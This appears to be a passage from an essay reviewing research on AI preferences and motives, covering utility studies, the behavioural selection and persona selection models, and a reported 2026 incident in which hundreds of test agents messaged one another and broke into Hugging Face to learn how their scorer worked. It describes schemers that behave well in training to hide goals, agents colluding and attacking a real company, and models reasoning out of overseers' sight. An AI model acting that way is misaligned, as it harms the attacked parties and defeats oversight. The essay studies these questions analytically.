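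A more basic question is whose values these are. Mazeika and colleagues also asked a model to answer as various American politicians, and the fitted utilities differed as expected. The correlation was 0.98 between those for Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, and 0.13 between those for Sanders and Donald Trump. So a language model can produce sensible rankings for many different people. Coherent answers show that the network can represent a ranking, but not that it uses that ranking to direct its own behaviour. The evidence from open questions is more relevant, although naming a painting is still only a verbal answer.

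Larger models also have more similar utilities, which Mazeika and colleagues tentatively attribute to pre-training on overlapping text. But post-training can change a model's utilities. When the researchers trained a small model on the choices of a simulated citizens' assembly, its political bias fell, including in new scenarios.

### Adding a neutral option

Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, argue that such results depend heavily on how the researcher asks. They gave five leading models 180 questions from international opinion surveys and changed only the presentation, either reversing the order of the options or asking for a number instead of a worded answer. These changes often shifted the answers by more than the typical difference between countries.

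In another experiment, models chose between pairs of job applicants' cover letters that differed in tone, for example how much they emphasised the individual or the group. Some preferences changed a great deal when the models were asked for an explanation before the rating. The preference between long-term and short-term outlooks moved by 0.77 on a scale from −1 to 1.

Khan and colleagues then returned to the value of lives in different countries. When GPT-4o had to choose from a four-point scale with no neutral answer, it favoured some countries over others, much as Mazeika and colleagues had found. When they added a neutral fifth option, GPT-4o chose it in every comparison. Khan and colleagues conclude that models largely construct their answers to fit the question, and that researchers shouldn't treat the answers as stable preferences.

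Mazeika and colleagues had anticipated part of this objection. They repeated their questions in seven languages, with typing errors, with different labels and wordings, and in the middle of long programming tasks, and the utilities of GPT-4o and a smaller version hardly changed. They also examined cases where a model answers "A" regardless of the order of the options. GPT-4o did this when choosing between $3,000 and a car, but it consistently took the money at $10,000 and the car at $1,000. They treat answering "A" in both orders as indifference between the options, and the fitted utilities predicted the model's other choices much better when they did so.

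All these checks keep the forced choice, which Khan and colleagues removed, so the two sets of results are compatible. GPT-4o may lean towards some countries when it has to choose but still prefer not to choose, as a person with no strong view about two brands of tea might. Alternatively, post-training may have taught the model to say that all lives are equal without changing how it would act. One could test this by having it allocate a limited budget between rescue efforts in several countries, with no mention of preferences, and checking whether the same ranking appears.

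The car example is also consistent with a preferential gap of the kind Thornley describes. If GPT-4o were indifferent between the car and $3,000, it should switch to the money at $3,001. If it couldn't compare them, it might keep answering "A" over a range of amounts above and below $3,000. The three amounts in the example are too far apart to distinguish these two cases.

Khan and colleagues point out that their experiments are narrow, and they don't rule out that language models have stable preferences in some circumstances. They recommend that researchers register their methods in advance and have others try to overturn the results.

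### Motives that training selects

Where a model's motives came from affects what it will do in new situations, so we would want to know their origin even if we could list them. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, from late 2025, by Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, starts from the principle that we should expect an AI system to have motives whose resulting behaviour causes training to strengthen them. This can happen through reward, but also in other ways. For example, if developers later train a model on some of the text it wrote, a motive can spread by influencing what the model writes.

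Suppose that training rewards a model for code that passes its tests. At least three kinds of motive would do well:

- The model wants whatever training strengthens, such as a high score. Mallen and Shlegeris call this a fitness-seeker.
- The model has some other long-term goal and writes good code so that it will keep its influence. They call this a schemer.
- The model has a patchwork of narrower drives, such as liking tidy code and disliking error messages, which together earn high scores. This resembles the picture in shard theory.

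All three write the same code in training, just as seeking the coin and running to the end of the level produce the same button presses. In replies to comments on the post, the author expects a fitness-seeker to behave in use much as it did in training, and to want things fairly limited in scale and time. But a schemer might behave very differently once it had the opportunity, which the author considers close to the worst case.

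Which of the three we get depends both on selection and on which motives training can easily reach from the initial network. A later post, *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, adds that the account leaves out the effects of reflection. A model that thinks about its own motives might revise them, as people do, and the revised motives may differ from those that training selected.

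### A character learned from text

*The Persona Selection Model*, by the Anthropic researchers Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), argues that a network learns in pre-training to imitate all sorts of characters, real and fictional, because it has to predict what they will say. Post-training then selects one of them, the Assistant, and refines it. On this view, people who talk to an AI assistant are talking to something like a character in a story that the network is writing, so the motives that matter most are the character's.

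This would explain some odd behaviour. Anthropic's *The persona selection model* reports that the company's model Claude once promised to bring staff their snacks itself, dressed in a blue blazer and a red tie. Developers would have no reason to reward a model for saying this, but it is a natural thing for a human character to say.

The persona account also offers an explanation of why narrow training sometimes has broad effects. Training a model to write insecure code can make it behave harmfully in conversations unrelated to code. According to Envisioning's *Persona selection model*, someone who slips security flaws into other people's programs is probably malicious in other ways, so the training shifts the network towards a malicious character. The effect disappears if the prompts in the training data explicitly ask for harmful code, according to *Anthropic Proposes Persona Selection Model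 to Explain AI Assistant Behavior* (2026), because writing such code on request, say for a security class, doesn't suggest a bad character.

Behavioural selection can also explain this result. When the prompt asks for insecure code, a motive to follow instructions is enough to produce it, so training strengthens that motive instead of a malicious one. But the selection principle doesn't explain why a motive to insert security flaws should come with other bad motives. The persona account explains this by the fact that these traits occur together in human writing. Its weakness is that "what sort of person would do this?" often has several plausible answers, and it is easy to pick the one that fits after seeing the result.

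The two accounts overlap, since a character can be one of the patterns that training selects. Their predictions differ more clearly for long reinforcement learning. If selection by results is the main influence, more of it should push a model towards motives that earn high scores, even if no human character ever had them. If the persona is the main influence, the model's motives should continue to combine in ways that make sense for a person. An honest Assistant might then decline to cheat on a test even after training that would have rewarded cheating, provided it rarely tried cheating during that training. Envisioning notes that the researchers leave open whether the persona account will hold as post-training changes and grows.

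These views also suggest different remedies. Marks and colleagues recommend adding good examples of AI characters to the training data. On the selection view, it is at least as important to make sure that bad motives don't lead to behaviour that training rewards. To compare the influence of training text and rewards directly, researchers could pre-train two networks on text that differed only in how it portrayed AI systems, then give both the same reinforcement learning until they behaved alike on every training task. If the networks still differed in unfamiliar situations, the portrayals would have had a lasting effect on their motives.

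*From personas to intentions towards a science of motivations* rightly objects that most research on personas describes how models behave in ordinary conditions, which isn't enough to tell why they behave that way. For example, the Assistant can be described as "helpful" and "honest", but so could a schemer that behaves well during training to hide other goals. The paper also rightly points out that some motives may have no good description in words.

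### What the agents at Hugging Face wanted

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing for their hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, published its findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026). About 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another had been exchanging messages, and about 700 of them joined the attack. METR concluded that their main motive seemed to be to understand how the test's scoring program worked, rather than to steal the answers.

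Levine adds that hundreds of agents got the goal of hacking the site from another AI agent, not from a human. This is compatible with METR's conclusion, since one agent may have proposed the attack to learn about the scorer, and others may have joined because a message suggested it. If so, the agents may not all have wanted the same thing, just as people in a crowd may not.

Understanding a scorer also seems to be a means to another goal. An agent might want to understand it to get a high score, as we would expect of a fitness-seeker. It might want to learn what the testers really wanted, so that it could do the task properly. Or it might be playing a hacker in a contest, as the persona account would allow. To distinguish between these explanations, we would have to change the situation, as Kenton and colleagues do with their mouse. If the agents had received a full description of the scorer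 at the start, an agent that only wanted to understand the task should have lost interest in the attack. An agent that wanted a high score might still have attacked if the description revealed a way to cheat.

Levine reports that the investigators relied on transcripts of the agents' written reasoning. This is better evidence than a person's later explanation of an action, because a language model reads what it has written before it continues, so the text is part of the process that produces the action. In the grid-world study, the model had usually settled on its move by the end of its reasoning, and probes could predict the move much better from that point. If an agent writes that it needs to find out how the scorer works and then looks for the scorer, the written aim probably helped direct the search.

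Transcripts are weaker evidence about why the agent had that aim. Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote that it should probably measure the blocks again but didn't, and nothing it wrote explains why it stopped. A model may also leave out considerations that affected it, or give the reasons its training has led it to give. A schemer would have a motive to leave its real goal out of the text. A transcript that shows a sinister motive is therefore more informative than one that doesn't.

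To check a stated motive, researchers could restart an agent from a point just before it joined the attack, in a properly sealed copy of the environment, and remove the sentences about the scorer or the message that proposed the attack. If the agent then usually did something else, those words had helped cause it to join. If it still joined the attack, the motive must have been somewhere else, perhaps in the network's connections or in another part of the prompt. The experiment depends on the agent writing out its reasoning. Levine warns that new models are increasingly able to reason without writing anything down, and editing their transcripts would leave much of that reasoning in place.
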